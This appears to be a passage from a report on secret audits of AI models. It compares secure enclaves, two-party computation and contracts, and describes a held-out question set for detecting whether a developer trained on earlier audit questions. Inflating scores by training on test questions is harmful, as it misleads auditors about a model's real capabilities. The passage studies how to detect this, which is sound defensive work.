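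An auditor can partly check such promises by writing two equally difficult sets of questions, using one in the first audit and keeping the other in reserve. If a later model did much better on the used set than on the reserve set, that would suggest the company had trained on the used questions. With 385 questions in each set, chance alone could produce a gap of about 7 percentage points, so the check would detect heavy training on the questions but not a slight leak. It would also use up the reserve set.

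The pilots suggest that computing isn't the main obstacle to secret audits in enclaves, since Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review are now the primary bottleneck. This is partly because enclaves run models at almost full speed, so computing could still be a major concern with homomorphic encryption or a dealer. The pilots also weaken the case for using technical secrecy in place of contracts, because the parties still needed lawyers and had to review code as well. By contrast, Beers and Toner report that the software in the Dailymotion project made an extensive legal review unnecessary, but only one side in that project had secrets to protect.

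In a two-party protocol, each side runs its own software on its own machines, so with full malicious security neither would have to inspect the other's code. The parties would still have to agree on the model's architecture, the number format, the scoring rule and who receives the result.

Standard software and agreements would help with either method, because the parties could reuse them in later audits. Trask and colleagues hope that checking an enclave will eventually be as simple as looking for the lock icon in a web browser. Until then, a contract makes more sense for questions the auditor plans to use only once. Technical secrecy is easier to justify for a test the auditor wants to reuse for years, or for questions too dangerous to show to the company's staff.
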